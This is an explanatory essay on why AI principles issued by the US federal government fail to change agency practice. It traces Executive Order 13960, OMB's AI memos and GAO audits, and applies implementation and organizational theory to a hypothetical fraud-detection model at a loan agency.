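# Why high-level AI principles fail to change practice inside large organizations

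## From a declared principle to a working practice

A declared principle is a general statement of how an organization's artificial intelligence should behave or how its staff should use it, such as that the AI be safe or that someone monitor it regularly. Many companies, governments and international bodies have published lists of such principles since the late 2010s. Google issued one in 2018, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, followed in 2019. The US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies adopted their own in 2020, some months before the White House issued a set for civilian agencies. Auditors have since repeatedly found that staff were not doing much of what the principles called for. The implementation gap is this difference between what a principle or rule calls for and what staff do.

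Large governments are the best place to study the gap between principles and practice, because they publish their principles, most of their rules and many of their audits. The US federal government has published an unusually full record.

### Nine principles for the civilian agencies

*Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020, sets nine principles for AI in civilian federal agencies. The AI must be lawful and respectful of the nation's values; purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. The order does not cover defense and national security systems, research, or AI inside common commercial products such as word processors.

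Each heading has only a few sentences under it. Under "Regularly monitored", agencies must ensure that their applications are "regularly tested against these Principles", and should keep some means of switching off an application whose results go against its intended use. The order does not specify how often the tests should happen, who should run them or what measure they should use. One text covering both weather models and benefit claims could not sensibly set a testing interval, so somebody else has to. Agencies also had only to "strive to implement" their plans for bringing existing AI into line, "subject to existing resource levels", and nobody outside the government gained a right to enforce any of the order in court.

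### The American rules since 2020

Turning the principles into instructions was the job of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on spending and management.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 3, 2020 | President Trump signs Order 13960, with the nine principles and a duty to list AI uses every year |
| December 2020 | Congress passes the AI in Government Act, which obliges OMB to write a memo on AI to all agencies |
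| December 2022 | Congress passes the Advancing American AI Act, which makes the yearly lists a statutory duty |
| March 28, 2024 | OMB issues memo M-24-10, with a deadline of December 1, 2024 |
| January 2025 | President Trump orders OMB to revise the memo |
| April 3, 2025 | OMB replaces it with memo M-25-21 |
| April 3, 2026 | Deadline for agencies to carry out the practices in M-25-21 |

Agencies report their AI use each year in a use case inventory. They count by use case, which is one application of AI to one task.

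The U.S. Congress' *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020) requires each agency to post a plan for following OMB's memo within 180 days of receiving it, or to state in writing that it uses no AI. In its version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) gave OMB 270 days to write the memo, but OMB took more than three years, until 2024. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, reported that agencies could not write their plans because OMB had not issued the memo. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats this finding. For those years at least, the delay came from the center of government rather than the agencies.

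OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorted the riskier systems into "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI and told agencies to apply a set of minimum practices to both or stop using them. Its replacement merged the two classes, kept most of the practices and set a new deadline a year ahead. In April 2026, the federal technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Some had complied, others had reclassified systems or still had work left, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline altogether.

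Agencies have kept receiving new principles while still working on the old ones. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added a set for the language models agencies buy and gave them until March 11, 2026 to write those principles into procurement policy.

### What agencies owe for high-impact AI

The governing text is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), i.e., memo M-25-21. AI is "high-impact" when its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, people's civil rights, their access to credit, employment or government services, or their health and safety. For such AI an agency must carry out seven minimum risk management practices:

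1. test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
2. complete a written impact assessment, which a colleague who took no part in the development reviews and the official accepting the risk signs;
3. monitor the AI once it is in use;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
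7. take feedback from users and the public, again where appropriate.

An agency that cannot meet these requirements must safely discontinue the AI.

The 2025 memo loosened the monitoring requirements. In 2024, OMB required a human review at least once a year, with renewed testing in real conditions. Agencies must now conduct testing and "periodic human review", where feasible. OMB also dropped its requirement that agencies tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them.

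Agencies have three lawful ways to avoid the practices. The first is a waiver. Each agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a particular system after finding in writing, based on a risk assessment, that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer may not delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that it still holds. Agencies also publish a summary of each waiver, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set April 3, 2026 as the date for the first summaries. The second way is an exemption for small, short pilots that the chief AI officer certifies.

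The third way is self-classification, in which an agency decides for itself whether its system falls under the stricter rules. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in a long list of areas, but an official can rebut the presumption by sending the chief AI officer a written explanation. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could do this, and only with a documented risk assessment. Outside the listed areas, an agency has nothing to rebut. Self-classification is much easier than getting a waiver, so agencies are unlikely to use waivers much, and FedScoop found hardly any in use.

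How an agency interprets the words "principal basis" can determine whether safeguards apply to a tool. Hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Yet FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, advised agencies that AI which helps to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data and the logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official supplies the justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, presented the advice as a correction for "overly cautious" agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool which summarizes and recommends candidates will strongly influence who gets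 the job and still escape every safeguard. Both could be right. OPM's interpretation holds where the review really is independent, but an agency cannot establish that by classifying the tool, because it depends on how officials work.

### "Regularly monitored", step by step

Suppose an agency that guarantees loans to small firms uses a model to score each application for likely fraud, and an analyst holds up those with high scores. Of 10,000 applications a month, the model flags 500, and in the first months 300 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Another 100 frauds slip through. A year later the fraudsters have changed their methods. The model still flags 500 applications a month, which is probably the number the manager sees, but only 100 of them are frauds. The other 400 are from honest firms waiting for their money, and 300 frauds slip through.

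The principle "regularly monitored" requires somebody to notice problems. For that to happen, the principle must be followed by a government-wide rule, an agency policy, an assigned owner, a budget and staff, a documented procedure and daily use. An outside check should come after these steps.

The principle covers the loan model because it applies to every AI application in the civilian agencies, but it includes no measure of good performance. The government-wide rule is more specific but covers fewer systems. Loans and fraud detection are both on OMB's presumed list, so the monitoring practice applies unless the agency reasons as OPM did and decides that each hold is based on the analyst's judgment rather than the score. In that case, the principle still covers the model, but the agency has no specific duty to monitor it. OMB can fairly argue for drawing the line somewhere, because safeguards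 should be proportionate to risk. The rule can also leave gaps where it does apply. In March 2026, GAO found that OMB's government-wide guidance did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified, and a fraud model is likely to use the kind of financial records that raise them.

At the next step, agency policy, our example agency might copy OMB's definition into a handbook and leave the loan office to guess what it means for a fraud score. When FedScoop compared real agencies' published compliance plans, most had adopted OMB's definition, but some had more elaborate procedures for applying it than others.

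Someone then has to be responsible for monitoring. Under OMB's memo, the chief AI officer sets up monitoring processes, while officials at "the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk. The signature on the impact assessment therefore identifies who initially accepted the risk, but not who will check the loan model next March. The chief AI officer does not run the loan office, the head of the loan office may think the model is the IT department's responsibility, and the IT department may think it is the vendor's.

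An owner who is willing to monitor a system still needs staff to do it. Suppose that proper monitoring means investigating 200 flagged and 200 unflagged loans each month, at two hours per loan. That takes 800 hours a month, or about five full-time staff. Neither the order nor the memo provides funding for them. GAO interviewed officials at five agencies that buy AI, and its April 2026 report lists access to experts and "early testing and continuous evaluation" among the main difficulties.

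An organization has to write the procedure down and replace vague words with numbers. To help with this, GAO published a framework in June 2021 on governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions and audit procedures attached to each recommended practice. Its chief data scientist, Taka Ariga, described the aim in AFCEA's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility* as pushing "aspirations down to the practices, procedures and questions level". For monitoring, according to the summary in HSToday, the agency should write a plan, set an acceptable range for drift (the growing mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now meets) and document the results. The loan office would have to set a threshold, such as suspending the model if fewer than 40 percent of its flags prove correct. It would also have to check a sample of the loans that the model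 passed. A sample of 200 would contain about two frauds in the early months and about six a year later, so staff would need several months of samples to tell a real rise from chance.

Daily use can undo all of this. The analysts may skip the sample in the busy season, or they may finish their investigations but record the results in a case system that nobody connects to the model's records.

The last step is a check by someone outside the team. OMB collects the inventories, but the monitoring question on its 2025 form is multiple choice and covers only whether a process exists. Each large agency also has an inspector general, an auditor who works inside the agency but reports to both its head and Congress. When GAO published its document, FedScoop reported that inspectors general needed a framework of their own to assess AI credibly. In 2024 OMB suggested giving them a seat on agencies' AI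 governance boards, but its 2025 memo omitted that suggestion. GAO audits the whole government, but it can't compel agencies to follow its recommendations. Of the 35 AI recommendations it made to 19 agencies in December 2023, agencies had implemented four by July 2025, and OMB officials declined to meet GAO's auditors for the follow-up review. GAO can also turn to Congress. Its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, asked lawmakers to consider directing the Pentagon, which has its own AI principles, to act on earlier recommendations.

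### Three ways to fall short

The loan office can fail in ways that look alike to an outsider. It may not monitor the model at all, in which case nobody draws the sample or could produce a result if asked.

An organization may monitor a model only on paper. It has a plan, a named owner and a quarterly report, but the analysts work as they did before, and no figure in the report has ever led anyone to change the model. Sociologists of organizations call this decoupling, which means adopting a formal policy while daily work stays the same.

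The office may also sincerely do everything the rule asks and gain nothing. Proof of fraud often arrives only when a loan goes bad, perhaps 18 months later, so the monthly check might rest on the analysts' own opinion of each flagged file, formed after they have seen the model's score. If they agree with the model nine times out of ten, the report will show 90 percent accuracy even if 400 of that month's 500 flags are wrong.

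Each of these failures takes different evidence to detect. An agency can answer "yes" on the inventory form even if its monitoring exists only on paper or is done but doesn't help. An auditor who opens the files can usually tell whether anyone did the work. To learn whether the work helped, someone has to compare outcomes with and without it, which a compliance audit does not attempt. Agencies also classify their own models, so an agency that puts its model outside the high-impact class may follow every rule and still not fulfill the principle.

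### Four explanations

Researchers and auditors have offered four main explanations for the gap. The first, incentives, is that staff and managers gain little by following the rule and lose time or money when they do. The second, capacity, is that they would follow the rule but lack the people, skills, data, money or working systems. The third, auditing, is that nobody outside the team checks its practice, or that those who do look only at documents. The fourth, decentralization, is that one body writes the rule but separate units with their own budgets and chiefs carry it out, and the center has little power over them. These explanations overlap. For example, the loan office may have no analysts to spare for monitoring because its chief has never had a reason to ask for them.

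## What policy implementation research predicts

Capacity and decentralization were used to explain policy failures long before AI. In the early 1970s, American political scientists disappointed with the anti-poverty programs of the 1960s began to study what happens to a policy after a government adopts it. *Implementing Public Policy* (Hill and Hupe, 2025) recounts that scholars had until then mostly assumed that politicians gave clear instructions and officials carried them out. Most of the cases studied since come from job programs, schools and welfare offices, so they can be applied to AI principles only by analogy.

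### The Oakland jobs program

Policy implementation research took its name from *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984, first published in 1973), a book about a failed federal jobs program in Oakland, California. In 1965 Congress funded public works meant to bring jobs to the long-term unemployed, and a year later the Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, had about $23 million for Oakland. Under the main plan, the Port of Oakland would build an aircraft hangar with federal money and lease it to World Airways, a private airline, which would hire local unemployed people in return. EDA announced 3,000 jobs.

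The airline refused any contract that would let EDA reclaim money if hiring fell short. In 1968 the port reported that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned and asked EDA to pay. Construction waited while EDA used the request to press the airline on hiring, and EDA turned the request down in early 1969. The worker training plan needed approval from the airline, EDA, two other federal departments and a state agency. After almost two years of reviews, one of the federal departments vetoed it. The architects did not get contracts until mid-1971. By then EDA had spent about $10 million, and the program had produced fewer than 100 jobs, few if any of them for the long-term unemployed.

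O'Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, notes that the plan had funding, local organizations seemed to support it and there was little open conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky attributed its failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character", chiefly the number of approvals that people had to obtain and then keep. They called this the complexity of joint action.

Hardly anyone opposes AI principles, and the same was true of the Oakland plan, but the plan had $23 million to spend. *The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) says implementation begins only once a government has set the goals and committed the funds. By that definition, much of the 2020 executive order on AI never reached implementation, because agencies had to act within their existing resources. A theory built on the Oakland plan is therefore likely to understate the difficulty of carrying out a principle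 with no budget.

### The arithmetic of joint approval

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the Oakland program needed. If each has probability *p* and none affects the others, the probability that all 70 succeed is *p*^70. With a 95 percent chance for each agreement, the program has about a 2.8 percent chance of getting all 70, and the chance drops below half at the fourteenth. With 99 percent for each, the chance of getting all 70 is still only 49 percent. This explains why the book's subtitle includes the phrase "Why It's Amazing that Federal Programs Work at All."

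Some federal programs do work, so the calculation must be too pessimistic. *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982), by the political scientist Elinor Bowen, examines why. The original calculation assumes that each official answers once and that any refusal ends the program, but in practice people ask again. If every approval gets one retry with the same 95 percent chance, both attempts fail only 0.25 percent of the time, and the chance of getting all 70 approvals rises from 2.8 to about 84 percent.

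Bowen pointed to three other tactics. Officials can package several approvals into a single decision. They can build a bandwagon, so that each approval makes the next more likely. Or they can drop the parts of the policy that need the most consent, which makes it easier to implement but means it achieves less. OMB did something like this in 2025 when it stopped requiring agencies to tell people that AI had contributed to a decision against them.

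The same calculation applies to the loan office and its fraud model. Getting from the government-wide rule to daily use takes seven steps, counting budget and staff separately. The agency must also classify the model as high-impact, the vendor must hand over the model's scores, and the privacy office must let staff link those scores to loan records, which makes ten steps. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 percent.

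| Assumption | 70 approvals at 95% | 10 steps at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at each | 2.8% | 35% |
| Packaged into fewer decisions (ten and five), one attempt at each | 60% | 59% |
| One retry at each | 84% | 90% |

The jump from 35 to 90 percent depends on each attempt being independent, and retries often aren't. A budget office with no money in March will probably have none in April. If half of all refusals have a lasting cause like this, a retry raises the chance of success at each step only to 94.5 percent, and for the whole chain to about 57 percent.

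Steps also fail together. An agency with no data specialists will struggle to write the policy, find an owner and draft the procedure. Suppose that four in five agencies manage each step 98 percent of the time and the fifth manages it 58 percent of the time. The average is still 90 percent, but a randomly chosen agency now has about a 65 percent chance of completing all ten steps, compared with 35 percent if every agency managed each step 90 percent of the time. A weak agency has less than a 1 percent chance. The center of government would then do better to help the weak fifth than to simplify the procedure for everyone.

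Neither correction accounts for time. Unlike a hangar, which is built once, monitoring has to continue for as long as the model is in use, and during that time staff leave, budgets lapse and vendors change their software. If each of the ten steps has a 97 percent chance of still being in place a year later, all ten have a 74 percent chance of lasting one year and a 40 percent chance of lasting three. The persistence Bowen describes would therefore have to continue after the first success.

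Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) reexamined the model behind these percentages and found that its probabilities had no empirical basis and that it fits only one special case of how policies reach practice. It also suggested that success may require organizations to depend on one another, which the model's assumption of independence rules out. Hill and Hupe take Bowen's reply in a similar direction, suggesting that the theory of repeated games, in which each side remembers what the other did last time, may suit officials in different agencies better than probability theory because they deal with each other year after year. Repetition makes cooperation more likely when each side has something to offer, but it can also teach agencies not to cooperate. The few agencies that appear to have missed OMB's April 2026 deadline will judge the next deadline by what happened to them after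 they missed this one.

With any plausible figures, the calculation shows that a process can often fail overall even when each step is very likely to succeed, and that the result depends heavily on whether anyone asks again after a refusal. It does not forecast how many agencies will monitor their models.

### Staff who ration their time

In the arithmetic, the analysts at the end of the chain count as one more approval. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky started his analysis with people in their position. His *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about teachers, police officers, welfare caseworkers and other front-line staff who meet the public and have some freedom in how they handle each case. Lipsky argued that their decisions, and the routines they develop to get through the day, "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

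Lipsky argued that many people enter public service with some commitment to it, then find that large caseloads and thin resources make it impossible to do the job as they imagined it. They cope by handling people in standard ways and expecting less of themselves and their clients. Managers who respond with tighter control add to the pressure that produced these shortcuts. According to Hill and Hupe, readers often reduce this argument to the claim that front-line staff are hard to control, which is less sympathetic to the staff than Lipsky was.

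The loan office shows how this could work for AI. Say the analysts have 1,000 hours a month, enough to spend two hours on each of the 500 loans that the model flags. A new monitoring procedure requires them to also check 200 loans that the model passed, which takes another 400 hours, but they get no extra time. They can leave 200 flagged applications waiting, many of them from honest firms. They can cut the time for every file from two hours to about 86 minutes and catch less fraud. Or they can skip the sample, which no applicant will notice. Skipping it is kindest to the people in the queue, and an analyst might do it out of conscience. In that office, "regularly monitored" then means checking however many passed loans the analysts actually check, regardless of what the handbook specifies.

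The analogy is weaker further up the chain. Procurement officers and data scientists have backlogs but no queue of applicants, so Lipsky's account of how service ideals wear down applies less well to them. AI also moves some of the discretion he described to whoever sets the score at which the model flags a loan. That person decides how many firms wait, and may work for a vendor and never see an application.

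Later scholars, though, have tended to side with Lipsky's approach on the general point. Hupe and Hill (2016), in *And the rest is implementation*, argue that studies which treat implementation as a technical matter, already settled by a policy's objectives, only partly explain disappointing results, because they pay little attention to ambiguity and conflict. In their view, studies of what happens at street level explain more.

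### Ambiguity and conflict

In 1995 the American scholar Matland proposed that the right theory depends on the policy. He sorted policies by how ambiguous their goals and means are and by how much the people involved disagree about them. This gives four types of policy, and a different factor mainly decides the outcome in each. The examples in the third column are his, as Hill and Hupe summarize them, and the last column adds a plausible counterpart from the federal rules on AI.

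| Type of implementation | What mainly decides the outcome | Matland's example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative (clear, little conflict) | Resources | Eradicating smallpox | Publish a use case inventory every year |
| Political (clear, much conflict) | Power | Busing pupils to desegregate schools | Discontinue high-impact AI that cannot meet the minimum practices |
| Experimental (ambiguous, little conflict) | Local conditions | Head Start, a preschool program for poor children | Keep AI "regularly monitored" |
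| Symbolic (ambiguous, much conflict) | Strength of local coalitions | Community action agencies, local anti-poverty bodies | Buy only "unbiased" language models |

Most of the nine principles of 2020, like "regularly monitored", are vague and few people object to them. For policies of this type, Matland expected results to differ from site to site, depending on who took part. He also thought that compliance checks would be of limited use and that the policy might become a lower priority. This implies that auditors who apply a uniform checklist to AI principles would miss much of what matters.

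A principle can also change type as it moves down the organization. A threshold, such as the loan office's requirement that 40 percent of flags be correct, removes the ambiguity. It would also force the office to switch the model off once fraudsters had changed their methods. The vendor could lose a contract, and the manager would have to explain any fraud that got through afterwards. People who accepted "regularly monitored" would have good reason to oppose the threshold. The low conflict at the top may therefore result from the vagueness. Hill and Hupe cite earlier work, including Hill's own, arguing that policymakers sometimes build unresolved compromises into a policy, which lets them avoid a hard decision or leave the people below to take the blame for failure.

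The dispute over hiring tools may have followed this course, since it arose over the personnel office's reading of "principal basis".

Hill and Hupe raise the difficulty of labeling a policy in practice. A requirement that AI be accurate is uncontroversial for a weather model but bitterly contested for a system that helps to deny benefits, so the same sentence belongs to different types in different agencies. A researcher who labels a policy after seeing its outcome can also make the scheme fit any result. The scheme still seems useful as a guide to what to look for. For example, *Ambiguity and conflict in policy implementation*, a study of an English health program, used it to examine how officials balanced local development against central direction and which should come first.

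### When guidance hardens

Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America and a former deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, argues in *Recoding America* (2023) that flexible guidance tends to turn into rigid procedure as it passes down a hierarchy. Officials risk blame for leaving out a requirement but rarely for adding one, so each level makes the guidance a little stricter.

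One of her cases begins with a 1996 law that required federal agencies to plan their information technology as a coherent whole. The law never mentioned an enterprise service bus, a type of software that connects other programs, but after several layers of guidance, the contract for new GPS satellite control software required one. Engineers could see that the component was unnecessary, and it slowed the system down. In *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity* (2024), Pahlka extended the argument to AI, warning that well-meant safeguards could become rigid requirements in the same way and keep agencies from using helpful tools.

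A policy can weaken on its way down, as Pressman and Wildavsky describe, and still grow, as Pahlka describes, because it can lose purpose while it gains paperwork. If each of ten levels preserves 90 percent of a policy's purpose, about 35 percent is left at the bottom. If each also adds a tenth to the paperwork, the paperwork ends up 2.6 times as long. OMB's "periodic human review" might reach the loan office as a quarterly form with 40 fields. Analysts with no hours to spare would copy most of the answers from the previous quarter, and the agency would have more procedure and less monitoring than anyone intended. This fits Lipsky's account, since he expected added control without added time to produce routine.

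Pahlka's main disagreement is with Matland, who expected each site to carry out ambiguous, uncontroversial policies in its own way. She expects sites to carry them out strictly. The federal record so far is mixed. The personnel office's complaint about overcautious agencies fits Pahlka's view, but an agency that reclassifies a system to escape the stricter rules is loosening them. Both could happen if officials are strict about requirements they can meet with documents and lax about those that would force them to give up a system they want to use. If so, impact assessments should grow longer over time while fewer systems need one.

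The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. Someone who fears that a rule will fade may be tempted to write it in more detail, but on Pahlka's account each added detail becomes another needless requirement, like the enterprise service bus. Richard Elmore, an early implementation scholar, suggested starting with the choices that staff face and working back to the rules and resources that would help them. He later added that some policies are best left fluid until frontline staff have worked out the details. Eugene Bardach, whose *The Implementation Game* (1977) treats implementation as a set of political games, admired Frank Lanterman, a California legislator who spent the last part of his career overseeing how his own mental health reform was carried out. Lanterman removed practical obstacles, influenced appointments and promoted further legislation where the reform needed it. Someone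 in that role can revive a fading policy and can also tell an agency that it has misread the rule. Few AI principles have had such a person, and the federal ones have already passed from one administration to the next twice.

### Predictions for capacity and decentralization

Pressman and Wildavsky attribute implementation failure to decentralization. The Oakland program they studied had money and goodwill but failed because it needed so many separate approvals. If they are right, AI practices will be adopted last in systems that cross the most organizational boundaries, such as a model that a vendor built, one bureau pays for and another bureau uses. Giving each unit more money should help only modestly.

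In Bowen's reply, the two explanations depend on each other. Many separate units are manageable if someone has time to go back to each of them, so capacity matters most in the offices that do the coordinating. A chief AI officer who also has another full-time job will ask each unit once but may not follow up.

Lipsky argues that front-line workers are short of time, so giving them more should help. But he also described needs as practically limitless, so the queue of applications may absorb any new analysts. His account therefore predicts that reserving hours for monitoring will produce much more monitoring than a general increase in staff. If central offices press for monitoring without reserving hours for it, front-line staff should end up filling in more forms.

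Under Matland's scheme, a lack of capacity explains failure only when rules are clear and uncontroversial. Extra funds should therefore improve the yearly inventories quickly but do little to make a bureau switch off a tool it values, because that depends on who has the power to insist. For vague principles, decentralization may even help, since separate units can try different ways of monitoring, provided that somebody compares the results.

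If Pahlka is right, engineers who work close to the system and are allowed to use their judgment will improve it, while more compliance staff in the layers between them and leadership will add requirements. She would expect a flat agency with a few capable technologists to outperform a deep hierarchy with a large governance office.

Whether central policymakers should prevail over those who implement their policies is a separate question. Barbara Ferman, as reported by Hill and Hupe, sees the gap between policymaking and implementation as another check on power in a political system designed to divide it. A bureau that resists a badly drafted AI rule may be protecting the public, even though its missed deadlines will count as failures.

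Comparing small agencies with large departments is one way to tell these theories apart, because small agencies need fewer approvals but also have fewer staff. If small agencies carry out the practices sooner, that favors the theory that decentralization is the main obstacle. If they lag because the one person who understands the system has no time, as they report it, that favors the theory that the main obstacle is a lack of capacity. The comparison needs to be system by system, because large departments run far more AI, including most of the kinds that the stricter rules cover.

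## What theories of incentives and audit predict

An agency with enough staff and few approvals to obtain can still fail to follow a rule because nobody there gains from following it. Sociologists, economists and accounting scholars have each explained how this happens, but they disagree about how much additional checking would help.

### Adopting a rule to look responsible

Many organizations have charts, policies and procedures from which a visitor would learn little about how staff spend the day. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations adopt such structures because lawmakers, professions and the public expect them, as well as to coordinate complicated work, which was the standard explanation. Having the expected offices and policies gives an organization legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as properly run. Legitimacy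 brings in money and offers some protection when things go wrong.

One of their examples is the No Smoking sign. The owner of a building needs one to avoid a charge of negligence, even if nobody enforces it. Another is the econometric forecast that nobody in the company reads or believes. It reassures investors, and managers whose plans fail can point to it to show they were careful. An AI policy can serve an agency in the same way.

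An agency that adopts a rule for this reason may be sincere about it and still not follow it. General rules often fit particular cases badly; a compulsory curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a class. Rules from different sources also conflict. The loan office's privacy policy might require it to delete applicants' bank records after a year, while monitoring the fraud model requires keeping them for 18 months, because a fraudulent loan can take that long to go bad.

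Meyer and Rowan considered several responses to a rule that doesn't fit the work and found a drawback in each. An organization that refuses the rule loses legitimacy, and one that applies it rigidly can't deal with the people it serves. Admitting that the rule doesn't fit discredits it, and promising reform concedes that the present arrangement is wrong. They expected most organizations in this position to keep the formal structure and let staff work around it, which is called decoupling. The arrangement holds because managers, staff and outsiders assume that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan called this confidence "in no way fraudulent", since people who believe in the organization also work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. An analyst who never draws the monthly sample may still phone a colleague when a new kind of fraud turns up, which is a kind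 of monitoring that an auditor won't find in the files.

The theory also predicts that organizations of this kind will avoid inspection, and that the outsiders who fund and oversee them will mostly go along, because inspecting people openly implies that they may not be doing their jobs. It therefore treats weak auditing as part of the arrangement between these organizations and their overseers, rather than as the result of a shortage of auditors.

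Decoupling should be worst where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan noted that customers and governments can inspect a car but can't so easily discredit a high school graduate. A weather model is like the car, since anyone can compare its forecast with the next day's weather. The loan model is harder to check, like the graduate. If this is right, agencies will monitor their weather models in earnest and their fraud models only on paper, although OMB's stricter rules are meant for the fraud models. Meyer and Rowan also expected organizations in one field to look alike on paper and vary widely in practice, so similar compliance plans would be weak evidence of similar conduct.

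Their article argues from examples, many of them about schools and hospitals, and proposes tests without running any. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) later addressed the question of sincerity through fieldwork on how 17 multinational companies responded to outside pressure, using 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms. Companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where units responded locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes arose without intent. Large companies are not agencies, but the finding is a reason not to infer motives from results. A reader who knows only that the loan office's sample is missing can't tell whether one manager never intended to draw it or three managers each thought it was someone else's job.

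### Practice that misses its purpose

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the research on decoupling and argued that it had concentrated on the less important kind, policy–practice decoupling, in which staff don't do what the policy prescribes. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the policy but it doesn't serve its purpose. Bromley and Powell think this second kind has become more common and does more damage, because outsiders now press organizations harder to do what their policies say. The analysts who "confirm" the fraud model's flags after seeing its scores are an example of means–ends decoupling.

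Theories of audit predict three consequences when an organization monitors work whose effects are unclear: its internal structure grows more complicated, it goes through repeated reforms, and it diverts resources from its main goals. Some of this has happened in the federal government. Since 2020, agencies have added chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories and waiver reports, and OMB has written its main AI memo twice. But the change of president before the second memo is enough to explain it, so that memo is weak evidence for the theory.

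The two kinds of decoupling need different remedies. If the analysts skip the sample, an auditor who asks to see it can get them to draw it. If they draw it but it reveals nothing, the auditor makes things worse by ensuring that the loan office spends 800 hours a month on a reassuring but uninformative number. To fix that, somebody has to compare the analysts' opinions with what later happened to the loans and change the procedure if the two don't match. This is difficult where means–ends decoupling is likely, because the connection between the work and its result is hard to see there.

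### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists predict a similar gap without appealing to legitimacy. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer whose worker divides attention among several tasks. The employer can't see effort, only an imperfect measure of results, *x*, and pays a wage of *αx + β*, where *α* is the strength of the incentive and *β* is fixed pay. The worker doesn't mind working up to some number of hours but dislikes working longer.

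Suppose the burden of a job depends only on the total hours worked. A worker will then divide time between two tasks only if an extra hour on each pays the same. If nobody can measure the second task, an hour on it pays nothing, so any reward for the first will lead the worker to spend every hour on it. An employer who needs both tasks done should therefore pay a fixed wage, even when the first task is easy to measure.

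Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why homeowners' contracts with builders seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though homeowners suffer badly from delays and commercial construction contracts often include one. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, but homeowners mostly can't, so a bonus for speed would get them a quick, careless job.

The same applies to delivery and safety work on AI. Suppose a developer willingly works 40 hours a week on the fraud model, and the agency asks for 30 on delivery and 10 on safety work, such as testing whether the model wrongly flags new firms with short credit histories. The agency can see whether a release is on time but not whether the tests were thorough. When it starts rewarding punctual releases with praise or a better chance of promotion, the developer works 45 hours a week, all on delivery. The agency gets 50% more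 delivery work than it asked for and no safety tests, although nobody decided against safety.

Real tasks are rarely so interchangeable, and the model has a more general form. Assume that the employer can measure delivery perfectly and safety work not at all, and that the developer does some safety work unprompted. The best reward for an hour of delivery is then

*α = B₁ − d × B₂*

where *B₁* and *B₂* are the values to the agency of an extra hour of delivery and of safety work, and *d* is the amount of safety work that each extra hour of delivery displaces. If an hour of delivery is worth 10, an hour of safety work is worth 20 and *d* is one half, the best reward is zero. If *d* is only a fifth, it is 6. It can also be negative, when the two tasks help each other. An automated set of tests that runs before each release may speed up delivery as well as make the model safer. With *d* at minus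 a fifth, the best reward rises to 14, more than delivery is worth by itself. So the conflict between speed and safety depends partly on tools, and an agency that makes testing easier can reward speed with less harm.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other solutions. One is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another on fixed pay. Another is to restrict what people may do, which they regard as a substitute for rewards when results are hard to measure. OMB's requirement that a colleague outside the development team review each impact assessment partly does both. Each solution has a drawback that Pressman and Wildavsky would recognize, since a separate reviewer is one more person whose approval the project needs.

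Some of the cited evidence fits the model well. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff, rather than paying outside agents on commission, was how hard it was to measure what each salesperson sold. The model is harder to apply to government offices because civil servants already receive mostly fixed pay, which is optimal in the model for work that is hard to measure. It applies to them only if deadlines act like a bonus, which seems plausible where superiors notice late releases but skipped tests go unnoticed.

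### The price of an honest label

Self-classification gives an official a simpler choice. In an example with invented figures, labelling the fraud model "high-impact" commits the loan office to 200 hours of work, such as testing and an impact assessment. If the office leaves the label off, there is a 5 percent chance that someone will check, and the penalty if they do is equivalent to 1,000 hours of work. It might include rework, hearings and damage to the official's career.

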